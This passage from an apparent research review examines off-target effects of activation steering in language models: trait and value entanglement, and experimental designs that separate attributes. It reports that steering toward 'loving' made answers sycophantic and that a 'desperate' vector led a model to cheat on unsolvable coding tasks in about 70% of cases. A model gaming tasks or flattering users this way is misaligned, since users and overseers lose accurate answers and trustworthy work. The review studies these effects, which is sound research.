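At a strength of 1, the careless vector itself raises carelessness by 81 points. If the two vectors are equally long, the nervous vector contains 0.6 of a careless vector, yet it raised carelessness by only 7.7 points. In this case, similarity greatly overstated the danger. (The comparison is rough, because a vector at 0.6 of its strength may have much less than 0.6 of its effect.)

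*PERSONA* concludes that steering remains well targeted, because carelessness changed less than a fifth as much as nervousness. But the change in nervousness was very large, and carelessness still rose to more than six times its starting level. That could matter a great deal to someone who wanted a character to be nervous but not careless.

In another test, the researchers held steering toward "outgoing" constant and varied steering toward "compassionate". Extraversion moved by no more than 1.2 points from its level without compassion steering, but agreeableness also had little room to move because it started at about 90 out of 100. Per unit of steering strength, the off-target effect averaged 0.6 points and the intended effect 5.3, so the ratio was about 11%, not far below the 18% for nervous and careless.

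A high starting score can also hide an off-target effect. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable" have a similarity of 0.751, higher than that of "nervous" and "careless". But the unsteered model already scored 93.5 for dependability, so even a strong push toward dependability could barely have raised the score.

Small side effects can add up when researchers steer several traits at once. The nervous vector raised carelessness by 7.7 points and the inventive vector raised it by 0.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. A character built from ten traits could therefore also show a substantial amount of an unintended eleventh trait.

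### Loving and sycophantic

The closest real counterpart to the kindness example is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Anthropic, computed vectors for 171 emotion words, including "kind" and "loving", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. Each vector is the average activation on the stories for one emotion minus the average across emotions. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

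Many of the topics involve families, such as two siblings inheriting their grandmother's house. Every emotion had the same topics, so the topics alone don't put a family theme into the loving vector. But the model could choose what to add to each story. A loving story about a delayed flight may well include a family waiting at the airport, which a story about boredom may leave out. The researchers say their vectors probably still contain some confounds of this sort.

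In one experiment, researchers steered a model while it answered users with implausible beliefs, and measured how sycophantic and harsh its answers were. Steering toward "loving" made the answers more sycophantic, while steering away from it made them less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user who had painted a flood six months before it happened asks what to make of paintings that predict the future. The unsteered model politely explains coincidence and selective memory, and suggests sealing a dated painting with a witness. Steered toward "loving", the model calls the user's ability "a profound gift" and asks what they would love to paint next. Steered away from "loving", it makes much the same points as the unsteered model, but more bluntly.

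A rater who is asked only how loving the second answer is would correctly give it a high score. The score would be misleading only if someone took it to mean that nothing else had changed. An answer can be loving without being sycophantic, just as a person can lovingly tell a friend that they are mistaken. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for this combination, "honest pushback delivered with warmth".

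The effect may not be specific to love, because steering toward "happy" and "calm" also made the answers more sycophantic. The three vectors may share a direction for pleasantness, as the vectors for unpleasant emotions seem to share one for unpleasantness. Removing the shared part, as Kuli did with the speech model, would help test this.

A target-only rating can also miss the effect of steering altogether. The researchers gave the model coding tasks that it could not solve honestly and steered it with the "desperate" vector. It cheated in about 5% of cases when they steered away from desperation and in about 70% when they steered toward it. But their example transcript of cheating under this steering shows no visible sign of desperation, so a rater scoring how desperate the text sounded would have concluded that the vector had no effect.

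Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, takes this mismatch as a reason to doubt that the vector represents an emotion at all. Stories about desperate characters are also stories about people running out of options. The vector may mainly represent that situation, and steering may lead the model to do what people in such stories do, whether or not they sound desperate. By the same reasoning, the loving vector might partly represent comforting someone, a situation in which people seldom argue about the facts.

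The mismatch alone is not conclusive, because an internal representation of an emotion could influence a decision without affecting the wording. Peiris reports no new experiment but proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes that Anthropic had analysed with other tools, to see whether the two methods pick up the same thing. The underlying objection is sound either way, since naming a vector after an emotion does not remove whatever else differed between the stories.

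### Three kinds of specificity

Sycophancy is a particularly awkward off-target effect because the steered answers remain fluent and on topic. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, offer a way to say what the usual quality checks miss. They divide specificity into three kinds, which would apply to the loving vector like this:

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Example for loving replies |
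|---|---|---|
| General | fluency and unrelated abilities | the model still writes clearly and solves maths problems |
| Control | attributes closely related to the target | it still corrects a user's false belief |
| Robustness | those related attributes, when the input is unusual or misleading | it still does so when the user presses hard for agreement |

For each kind, they compare a score before and after steering. They also reviewed 12 earlier benchmarks and steering methods. Eight had tested general specificity, usually through fluency or exam questions, two had tested control specificity, and none had tested robustness. A study that pairs a target-only rating with a fluency score also tests general specificity, but not control specificity or robustness.

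In one of their experiments, Goyal and Daumé successfully steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Fluency, exam results and answers to questions without supplied text largely held up, so the models passed the tests for general and control specificity. But they also became easier to mislead with irrelevant text. Similarly, a kindness vector could have no effect on the family theme in stories about tax audits but greatly increase it in stories about holidays. An average over one set of prompts would not reveal this difference.

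Goyal and Daumé also report that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety behavior. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation framework, reports the same effect.

Concern about the side effects of steering goes back at least to Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), a case study in using steering to reduce social bias. Goyal and Daumé cite it as evidence that steering can damage a model's general abilities. Chang and colleagues cite it when they argue that a single score cannot show changes in other aspects of behavior.

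### How far people checked the scores

Apart from Chang and colleagues' formulas, most of the measurements of off-target effects above depend on LLM judges. Ong and colleagues had a second judge rescore some of the texts, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. Two judges can make the same mistake, though, and the comparison with human judgment was much weaker.

For that comparison, a language model drafted ratings of 20 texts for each of 15 behaviors, and one of the researchers corrected them without seeing the judge's scores. The ratings were therefore not fully independent of AI judgment. Their rank correlations with the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. Only four behaviors passed the team's threshold of 0.70: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies.

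The researchers list the nine strongest effects in the matrix. Six are changes in initiative or example-giving, neither of which passed. Only one is a change in a behavior that did pass, the increase in simplicity when they steered toward analogies. The other eight may be real, but there is little evidence that a person reading the texts would notice them.

*PERSONA* checked its judge more thoroughly. Three experts rated 200 responses without knowing the steering strength, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.91 on average. The responses came from strengths between −1 and 2, across which nervousness goes from almost absent to nearly the maximum, so agreement was fairly easy to reach. More importantly, the experts rated each trait only in the 20 responses generated for it. They did not rate the nervous responses for carelessness, so only the judge measured the off-target effect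 in that experiment.

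## Can one value be steered without moving related values?

Someone who steers a character toward nervousness seldom wants to make it careless too, but researchers disagree about whether such side effects are a fault when steering moral values. People who care about their friends also tend to care about strangers, so a model that becomes more benevolent and more concerned with equality may be changing much as a person would, or its steering vector may contain both values. To find out which, researchers have compared models with two maps of how values go together in people.

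### Two maps of human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people one has close contact with, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Conformity means holding back from acts that would upset others or break social norms. Tradition means respecting the customs of one's culture or religion.

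Neighboring values go together because the same actions often serve both. Opposite values conflict because pursuing one tends to hinder the other, as when someone who wants power over people has to disregard their equality. *Social values as arguments* reports that ratings from over 70 nations support this arrangement. Benevolence, conformity and tradition are neighbors, and *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Variability in Student Perceptions* explains that all three also concern a person's relations with others. A kind act is therefore often the expected or customary act too.

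The links between values are fairly loose, though. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of people's conversations, found a correlation of only 0.26 between scores for neighboring values and −0.17 between scores for opposite values. At 0.26, one value accounts for about 7% of the variation in its neighbor, so many conversations can score high on benevolence without scoring high on conformity.

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs and uses each country's average answers to place it on a simpler map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Examples of traditional answers are that God is very important, that abortion is never justifiable and that people should respect authority more. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Examples of survival answers are that homosexuality is never justifiable, that one should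 be careful about trusting people and that one would never sign a petition.

### Movement along the wrong axis

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tried to move three small models around this map. Models often choose the middle of the scale or refuse to answer when asked directly about their values, so the researchers used 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the policy. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option and converted the averages into a position on the map.

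They computed steering vectors from half of the dilemmas, using each dilemma's two options as a contrast pair. They then tested the vectors on the other half, with and without a prompt describing a person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. Combining the vector with a detailed prompt brought the models significantly closer to the country's real position in 22 of 24 tests.

The vectors did not keep to their own axis, however. To measure this, the researchers divided the movement on the unintended axis by the movement on the intended one, and called the result the entanglement ratio:

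$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

Suppose a vector for self-expression moves a model 1.2 units toward self-expression and 0.9 units toward secular-rational values. The ratio of unintended to intended movement is 0.9 divided by 1.2, or 0.75. A vector that moved the model only toward self-expression would have a ratio of 0.

| Entanglement ratio | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
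|---|---|---|---|
| Vector alone | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Vector and country prompt | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Vector and country prompt, workplace dilemmas only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The two axes are also linked in people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this link, but the figures only partly support that. If the two axes have equal spread, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.47 units higher on the other. Under plain vector steering, the models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units on the other axis for each unit on the steered one, at least one and a half times as far.

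The ratio also ignores direction. If the vector in the example had moved the model 0.9 units toward traditional values, the ratio would still be 0.75, even though that would reverse the human pattern. Random drift on the second axis never cancels out, because every movement counts as positive. The ratio also becomes unstable when the intended movement is small. In one test, a vector for the survival axis moved Qwen by 0.15 in one direction on workplace dilemmas and by 0.22 in the opposite direction on legal ones, for an overall shift of −0.0013. If Qwen had moved by just 0.1 on the second axis, the ratio would have been 77.

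Part of the coupling may come from the map. The significance tests used factor analysis to place each model on it, and this method normally gives every question some weight on both axes. If the entanglement ratios were calculated the same way, a model that changed only its answers about homosexuality would appear to move on both axes. The map also puts closely related subjects on different axes, with homosexuality on one and abortion on the other.

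### What the human checks cover

Two people and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether each of the 300 test dilemmas fitted its topic, was neutral between the options and was realistic. By majority vote, 296 passed. Agreement among the three was no better than chance, because raters who passed dilemmas at random at the same high rate would agree almost as often. Opus rated 25 dilemmas as biased toward one option, one of the people rated 15 as biased, and the other rated none. The check makes obvious faults in the dilemmas unlikely, but it doesn't show that the raters would have noticed subtle ones.

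In a more demanding second check, Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese people the ten survey questions directly and gave each of them 30 dilemmas, three per question. Direct answers significantly predicted the choices for six of the ten questions. The correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God but −0.30 for trust, which means that direct answers about trust predicted the opposite of the intended choice. The trust question should therefore hardly be counted as a success.

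Of the remaining five, four (God, abortion, authority and children's independence) belong to the traditional axis and only one, homosexuality, belongs to the survival axis. The dilemmas for happiness, petitions and economic security did not clearly measure what the survey questions measure. When steering toward secular-rational values moves a model on the survival axis, it is therefore unclear what has changed.

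The researchers compared each direct answer only with its own three dilemmas, so they didn't test whether people's answers about God also predicted their choices in the petition dilemmas. If those answers did, the dilemmas themselves would mix the two axes, and some of the entanglement would come from the test. The models only chose between A and B, so no one rated text from a steered model. The checks show that some of the dilemmas measure values in Vietnamese respondents, but not that steering changed one value or that a reader could tell which one it had changed.

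### Twenty values on a circle

With two axes, a researcher can see that a second value moved but not whether it moved more than an unrelated value would have. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used a finer version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values. For each value, they collected questions with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral. They then steered a model toward each value and measured how much more often it chose the value-expressing answers for every other value. The resulting 20 by 20 table resembles the cross-effect matrix that Ong and colleagues made for behaviors, except that Schwartz's theory predicts its entries.

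On this circle, neighbors are 18 degrees apart. The predicted relation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, 1 for a value with itself and −1 for its opposite. For caring, one of the two forms of benevolence, the predictions include:

| Other value | Steps away | Predicted relation |
|---|---|---|
| concern for equality | 1 | 0.95 |
| avoiding upsetting people (conformity) | 3 | 0.59 |
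| tradition | 5 | 0 |
| dominance (power) | 10 | −1 |

Before comparing the table with the theory, the researchers subtracted the average of each row and column, because some vectors are strong in general and some values are easy to raise. The adjusted table can therefore show which values gained more than others, but not whether any value stayed still. Suppose a vector raises neighboring values by 6 points and opposite ones by 2. Subtracting the average of 4 leaves +2 and −2, so steering would appear to have suppressed the opposite values, although they rose.

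Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four derive the steering from differences between activations, such as the difference of means, and three train a vector until the model gives the desired answer. In a Qwen model, one method of each kind made the model choose the target answers more often, by almost the same amount (9.4 and 9.6 percentage points). But the similarities between vectors matched Schwartz's predictions less closely for the trained method, with a rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the method based on activations. The best method reached 0.51.

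The same division appeared in the effects on other values. The researchers averaged the adjusted effects at each distance around the circle and scored how consistently they declined with distance, with 1 meaning a steady decline. In Qwen, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the trained ones 0.08 to 0.20. The trained vectors produced the target answers without much of the structure that links values in people. The gap was wider in a Llama model, but three of the four activation-based methods also steered toward the target more than twice as strongly in that model, so the comparison is less even.

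These were base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants. With the best method, the agreement between the vectors and the circle fell from 0.51 in the base version of Qwen to 0.33 in the assistant version. The evidence for a human structure is therefore weaker for the kind of model that people use.

### Asking for one value, or for two that conflict

Prompts produce similar side effects. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar various replies to everyday questions were to their own thoughts, and to complete a standard values questionnaire. A reply counted toward a value if people who held that value more strongly tended to rate the reply as either more or less similar to their own thoughts. The researchers then told GPT-4o that it valued one thing, such as power, and asked it to rate the same replies on the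 same scale.

| Steered toward | Power | Achievement | Security | Conformity | Tradition | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| power | +0.55 | +0.49 | +0.47 | +0.30 | −0.35 | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| benevolence | −0.27 | −0.26 | +1.08 | +0.41 | +0.21 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| tradition | −0.05 | −0.14 | +0.57 | +0.75 | +0.70 | −0.75 | +0.16 |

The row for power closely matches Schwartz's circle. Achievement, its neighbor, rose almost as much as power, and universalism fell by twice as much. Han and colleagues take this as the expected human pattern, but the scoring contributes to it. The same reply can count toward both power and achievement, so the two scores rise together. The researchers also subtracted the average over all replies from every score, so a rise in some values can lower others even if GPT-4o endorses them as much as before.

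Steering toward benevolence raised it by only 0.11, while conformity and tradition rose more and security rose by 1.08. Benevolence scores were already high without steering, so there may have been little room for an increase. But models generally score high on security too, and it still rose a lot. For six of the ten targets, including benevolence, some other value rose more than the target did.

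One way to test whether related values can be separated is to prompt a model to express one and reject the other. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, using prompts that describe a person who strongly or slightly values some things and rejects others. An LLM judge ranked each answer among texts of known intensity. When a prompt combined two similar values, their effects roughly added up. When it combined opposed values, the models tended to favor one at the expense of the other. For example, when asked to reject both conformity and hedonism, they clearly reduced one, while the other fell less or even rose slightly.

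When a prompt specified five values, the one that the person strongly valued largely determined the answer. If the prompt called for strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, universalism usually prevailed and benevolence moved back toward neutral. This may reflect the link in humans between caring for everyone and caring for one's friends, or it may be an effect of safety training. Some models' answers hardly changed when they were told to reject benevolence alone, and Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them. A request for strong benevolence without conformity would be a better test, because safety training is less likely to interfere with it.

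### Loss of control or human structure?

Dang and colleagues treat movement in related values as a limit on control, even if people show the same link. The best argument for this view is that a link that holds on average still has exceptions. A novelist may want a character who is devoted to her friends and despises custom, and such people exist. If the model makes her more conventional whenever it makes her kinder, it doesn't help the novelist that kind people are slightly more conventional on average. The same problem appeared when Gemma was steered toward Denmark's values, which are also a real combination. With a vector and a prompt, Gemma moved toward Denmark's position on one axis and away from it on the other, in family, workplace and legal dilemmas.

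Abootorabi and colleagues treat the right kind of movement in other values as a sign that the vector represents a value and not a shortcut to the expected answer. At its strongest, their argument is that a value is a reason that applies to many situations. Someone who comes to care more about other people's welfare will judge many cases differently, including some that a test files under another value. A vector that raised benevolence scores and changed nothing else might have altered only the answers on that test. The trained vectors in their study also moved other values, but in ways that the circle didn't predict, so in practice a vector without the predicted side effects may have different ones rather than none.

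Some evidence suggests that steering one value moves related values in predictable directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models with vectors computed from examples about moral concerns such as care, then measured Schwartz's values with a separate questionnaire. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases across 14 models, compared with 50% expected from guessing. However, *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the causal links between values in models differ significantly from those in people. It reduced side effects by using the model's own links as a guide, which suggests that knowing how human values are related is not enough to predict what steering will do.

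The two views conflict less than they seem to. When a user asks only for benevolence, it is reasonable by default for related values to move with it as they do in humans. But when the user asks for benevolence without conformity, the model should not become more conformist. Schwartz's circle also doesn't specify how far neighboring values should move, so even someone who welcomes the movement needs to measure its size.

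### Inherited correlation or failed targeting

Agreement with the circle doesn't show why related values moved together. The explanation may be a chain, in which moving one value moves the other because the model has learned the human link between benevolence and conformity, or a common cause, in which the steering vector contains both values. Both can produce the same circle because the texts used to build the vector also come from people.

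The two explanations predict different results in other tests:

| Test | Inherited correlation | Failed targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the vector from pairs that differ only in benevolence | conformity still moves | conformity stops moving |
| Compute it from a different collection of texts | similar movement | movement changes with the texts |
| Compare the size with changes in people | roughly equal | often larger, or in the wrong direction |
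| Compare near and distant values on the circle | near values move most | the order depends on the texts |

Abootorabi and colleagues came close to running the test with cleaner pairs. Many of their examples had labels for several values, so they repeated the analysis with a set in which about half had only one. The best method's agreement with the circle in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, as expected if shared labels had produced part of the structure. But the agreement for unsteered activations fell by a similar proportion, from 0.22 to 0.12, and the researchers suggest that the change in examples may explain the drop. Both explanations remain possible. About half the examples still had several labels, and the comparison measured how similar the vectors were, not whether other values moved.

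Two papers offer better material. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a negative partner for every positive example and kept everything unrelated to the value the same. This removes differences in setting, but the paired examples may still differ in a second value. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), every scene comes with two actions for each of 56 values, one that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, so no value is tied to a particular kind of scene.

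Correlations between values across countries or conversations are a rough standard for how much steering one value should move another, because they describe people who already differ. Steering changes a value, so the closest comparison is an experiment that changes the same value in people. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviewed 25 such experiments, which generally succeeded, with small to medium effects. *Psychological Balance Scale* offers some evidence that other values change too, describing an experiment in which endorsing health as a value activated others, including responsibility, family and helpfulness. An experiment that raised benevolence in people and also measured conformity would show how much conformity should change when benevolence is steered in a model with human values.

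GPT-4o's response to steering toward benevolence looks more like failed targeting, because a distant value moved more than the neighboring ones. Universalism and tradition, the immediate neighbors, rose by 0.24 and 0.21, while security, three places away, rose by 1.08. GPT-4o was steered with a prompt rather than a vector, so its interpretation of the prompt is the likelier cause. The results also count against a simple inherited correlation, which would be the same in both directions. Steering toward benevolence raised tradition slightly, but steering toward tradition lowered benevolence by 0.75.

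### When raters see more benevolence

Raters might give a steered story a higher score for benevolence because a daughter in it cancels a trip to look after her father. She may have done it because she cares about him, because her relatives expect it, or because it is her family's custom. The score can't show which motive the steering strengthened. Adding scales for conformity and tradition would not fully solve the problem, since the same act is evidence for all three values.

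Stories in which the values call for different acts are more informative. For example, a nurse might have to decide whether to let a dying man's partner in after visiting hours. Benevolence favors letting the partner in, while conformity favors following the rule. If steering raises the share of stories in which the nurse lets the partner in from 40% to 60%, greater conformity can't be the cause, because it would have lowered the share. If steering instead lowers the share to 25%, the vector has probably strengthened conformity more than benevolence, regardless of what raters say about the story of the daughter.

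If the figure stays at 40%, steering may have strengthened neither value or both equally. A story in which nobody's welfare is at stake, such as one about an office dress code, helps distinguish these cases. If steering also makes characters more obedient in that story, it has changed conformity. Testing tradition requires a separate conflict, such as a family custom that would hurt a guest.

The raters' judgments need the same scrutiny as the characters' choices. If raters call the nurse who keeps to the rule more benevolent than the one who opens the door, they are probably giving credit for good conduct in general. Han and colleagues found a related mismatch in two older collections of texts that annotators or language models had labelled with values. They asked people how closely a sample of the texts matched their own thoughts, and checked whether people who held the labelled value agreed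 with the text more. The results matched the labels for only 5% of the texts in one collection and 10% in the other. This doesn't prove the labels wrong, because a text can show benevolence without appealing especially to benevolent readers. But a benevolence label is a poor predictor of which readers will recognise their own values in the text.

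## How can steering tests be built so that attributes come apart?

The nurse's story separates benevolence from conformity because she can't satisfy both with one act. Researchers can build the same kind of separation into other steering tests before anyone rates a story. They can change the contrast pairs used to compute the steering vector, the prompts given to the steered model, or the vectors used for comparison. A family theme can affect a kindness score through the contrast pairs, the model's own associations, the test prompts or the raters, and each of these changes blocks only some of those routes.

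### Matching the contrast pairs

Making family themes equally common in both sets of stories keeps them out of the vector, but a stricter design makes the two texts in each pair identical except for the target. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) derives its text vectors from sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects per concept. Ong and colleagues used the same prompt and template for both texts in each pair, writing one with the behavior and one without it.

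Such short sentences leave little room for a family theme, but if two sentences differ in only one word, the vector may represent that word as much as the attribute. For example, subtracting "a chef is unkind" from "a chef is kind" might give a vector that makes the model call its characters kind without having them do anything kind.

When an example has no exact match, researchers can pair it with the closest one available. Hiramatsu and colleagues paired activations from their two sets of texts by similarity. Pairing this way can't remove a difference found throughout one set, such as the research vocabulary in their medical texts, because every possible match from that set has it.

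Before steering, researchers can quickly check whether the differences within individual pairs point the same way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when they do. Disagreement suggests that the pairs capture several things at once. Agreement is less informative, because the differences would also agree if every kind story included a family and no unkind story did.

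Balancing is hardest when a combination of attributes is rare, as warm replies without sycophancy were. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with news topics and sentiment in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*. In their training data, 70% of the sentences on every topic were negative and 30% were positive. They controlled GPT-2 with a learned prefix, a block of numbers placed before the text, rather than with a steering vector.

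Their method splits the representation of each sentence into a topic part and a sentiment part, and then recombines the parts:

$$\bar{z} = h_{\text{topic}} + h_{\text{opposite sentiment}}$$

The result represents a sentence that nobody wrote, such as a cheerful version of a gloomy business report. Liu and colleagues added these artificial examples to the training and also sampled the rarer real sentences more often. With imbalanced data, their method's average score for the requested attributes was 92.6 out of 100, almost the same as with balanced data (92.9). The strongest rival method fell from 92.2 to 86.2. Without the artificial examples, the new method's score was 90.5, and without the extra sampling as well, it was 88.5, so the two changes helped about equally.

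The method did not fully separate topic from sentiment. When the researchers gave world news the sentiment part of a business story, the world-topic score fell from 90.7 to 74.9. Every test also requested a topic and a sentiment together, so the results show that the model could produce rare combinations, but not that requesting a topic alone would leave the sentiment unchanged. The method also depends on a classifier to label the second attribute.

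Other methods change the steering vector rather than the data. Xenos and colleagues suppress directions of variation that the target concept's texts share with texts for other concepts. This should remove a family theme that appears across all the concepts, but a theme that appears only with kindness would probably be indistinguishable from kindness and remain in the vector. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) assigns style and truthfulness to two sets of directions at right angles to each other, although later layers can still mix them.

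Matched pairs can also test a finished vector. In 2026, a small independent project computed a "pro-human values" direction from 135 pairs of responses. In many pairs, the better response did something constructive and the worse one avoided acting, so the direction might have represented taking action instead. To test this, the author wrote six new pairs in which both sentences were equally assertive. In one pair, both sentences confront a problem directly, but one treats people with respect and the other humiliates them. The direction ranked the kind sentence higher in all six pairs, a result with a 1 in 64 probability by chance.

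However, a direction that ranks sentences correctly may still fail to steer the model. The direction separated held-out pairs perfectly at all five layers tested, but steering worked only at the earlier layers, and nobody had finished rating the steered text. A ranking test can show that a direction represents the wrong thing, but not how steering with it will change a story.

Matching contrast pairs on an attribute therefore prevents the pairs from confounding that attribute with the target, but it does not change the model's associations, the test prompts or the raters.

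### Holding the theme fixed

A factorial design varies two things independently and tests every combination. For the kindness example, a researcher would write one set of prompts for workplace stories with no relatives in them and another set for family stories. The model would answer each set both with the kindness vector off and with it on.

Suppose that the prompts hold the theme completely fixed and that steering raises the share of kind stories from 40% to 50% under both. Raters again start from 2 points and add two for a kind character and one for a family theme. The mean ratings are then:

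| Theme set by the prompt | Vector off | Vector on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Family | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Steering adds 0.2 to the mean rating and the theme adds 1.0. The raters are still as biased as before, but their bias is the same with the vector off and on, so it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Dividing 0.2 by the two points for a kind character gives the true rise of 10 percentage points. With open prompts, the same vector raised the mean by 0.7, which the same calculation would convert to a rise of 35 points.

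The two differences need not be equal. If steering raised the share of kind stories to 60% in the family stories, the mean there would be 4.2 and the steering effect 0.4. The vector would then have twice the effect in family stories as in office stories, which is called an interaction. Reporting only the average effect, 0.3, would overstate the effect in office stories. Raters who notice kindness more readily in relatives could produce the same pattern, so the researcher would need to look at the stories before attributing it to the vector.

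Because both versions of the model get the same prompts, the prompts can't explain the difference between them. As long as the stories keep to the prompted theme, a shift toward family stories can't raise the steered score either. But the vector still mixes attributes as much as before, and it may still put grandmothers in many of the stories when the prompt leaves the theme open. The design also controls only the theme that the researcher fixed, so steered stories might have become more cheerful or more detailed in both settings.

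Steered models can drift from the prompt's theme, as they did in *What Can We Actually Steer?*. If 30% of the steered workplace stories included family members, the mean rating for that cell would rise to 3.3, and the apparent effect of steering would grow from 0.2 to 0.5. Evaluators therefore need to count the stories with family members in every cell of the table.

Discarding the stories that broke the rule can make the comparison less accurate. For example, suppose 50 of 100 steered workplace stories are kind, and 25 of those kind stories bring in a family while none of the unkind ones do. Removing the family stories leaves 25 kind stories among 75, or 33%. Unsteered stories were kind 40% of the time, so steering would seem to have made the characters less kind. It is safer to reword the prompts or lower the steering strength until the theme holds in all the cells, and to report the leak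 as an off-target effect.

The wording of the prompts also needs some care. Ong and colleagues wrote prompts that give each behavior an occasion to appear without naming it. A story about an office on a deadline day gives characters a chance to be kind, while one about a farewell party for a much-loved colleague almost requires kindness, so steering can add little.

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used this kind of design to test a vector meant to make models less sycophantic. It paired two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. A less sycophantic model should correct the first user and still agree with the second, whereas a model that has merely become contrary would disagree with both.

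Two models were each scored in two ways, on complete answers and on continuations of the text. Steering improved the scores with mistaken users in all four tests. In three of them, it also lowered the scores with correct users, which suggests that it made the models more contrary rather than more truthful. With only mistaken users, as in the obvious test for sycophancy, all four results would have looked like successes.

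The results changed again when three people rated the models' free-form text. Steering made the DeepSeek model, which had failed both scored tests, state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without harming its answers to correct users. The Qwen model, which had passed one of the tests, improved by less than 2 points. The texts were cut off at 64 tokens, so longer answers might have given a different result.

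### Steering the theme itself

Researchers can add a condition that steers toward families alone. If family content explains a higher kindness score, this should raise the score too. In the example with open prompts, the kindness vector raised the mean rating from 3.1 to 3.8 while putting families in 80% of the stories. Suppose a family vector also puts families in 80% of the stories but leaves the share of kind stories at 40%. The mean is then $2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.6$, so a vector with no effect on kindness produces 0.5 of the 0.7-point gain.

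For a fair comparison, the researcher has to adjust the strength of the family vector until families appear as often as they did with the kindness vector. The remaining 0.2 is then the part of the rating that families don't explain. This works whether the families came from the kindness vector or from the model's associations.

This control is weak if the family vector comes from ordinary stories, because the vector will then contain some kindness itself. Suppose it raises the share of kind stories from 40% to 45%. The mean kindness rating becomes 3.7, which leaves only 0.1 for the kindness vector and hides half of a real effect. The workplace prompts can be used to check for this problem. If steering toward families raises the kindness rating on those prompts, either relatives have appeared in the workplace stories or the family vector also adds kindness.

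### Keeping the vector and changing the test

Many studies test vectors with multiple-choice questions, in which the target attribute can become tied to something as trivial as a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separate the two by leaving the vector alone and relabelling the answers. They call this cross-encoding evaluation. Their main data come from *NormBank*, which records whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The procedure has six steps:

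1. Show the model pairs of situations with the same setting and behavior but different correct answers, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.
2. Compute a vector toward one answer, such as "expected", and away from another, such as "taboo", from the activations just before the model answers.
3. Fix the vector, the layer, the position in the text and the steering strength.
4. Relabel the answers on new questions, for example with A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal.
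5. Measure how far steering raises the new letter for "expected" above the new letter for "taboo" (A above B). Then measure how far it raises the old letters in the same way (C above A).
6. Subtract the changes that random vectors of the same length produce.

A vector that represents the judgement should push the model toward A after this relabelling, while one that represents the letter should still push it toward C. The table gives the averages over four models and three pairs of judgements:

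| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift toward the old letter | Shift toward the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The scores are logarithms of probability ratios, so a shift of 3.00 makes the old target letter about 20 times as likely relative to the old alternative. In the last row, steering caused this shift while moving the model slightly away from the intended meaning. With the original labels, the letter and the meaning correspond to the same answer, so the usual test would have shown only the impressive 4.63.

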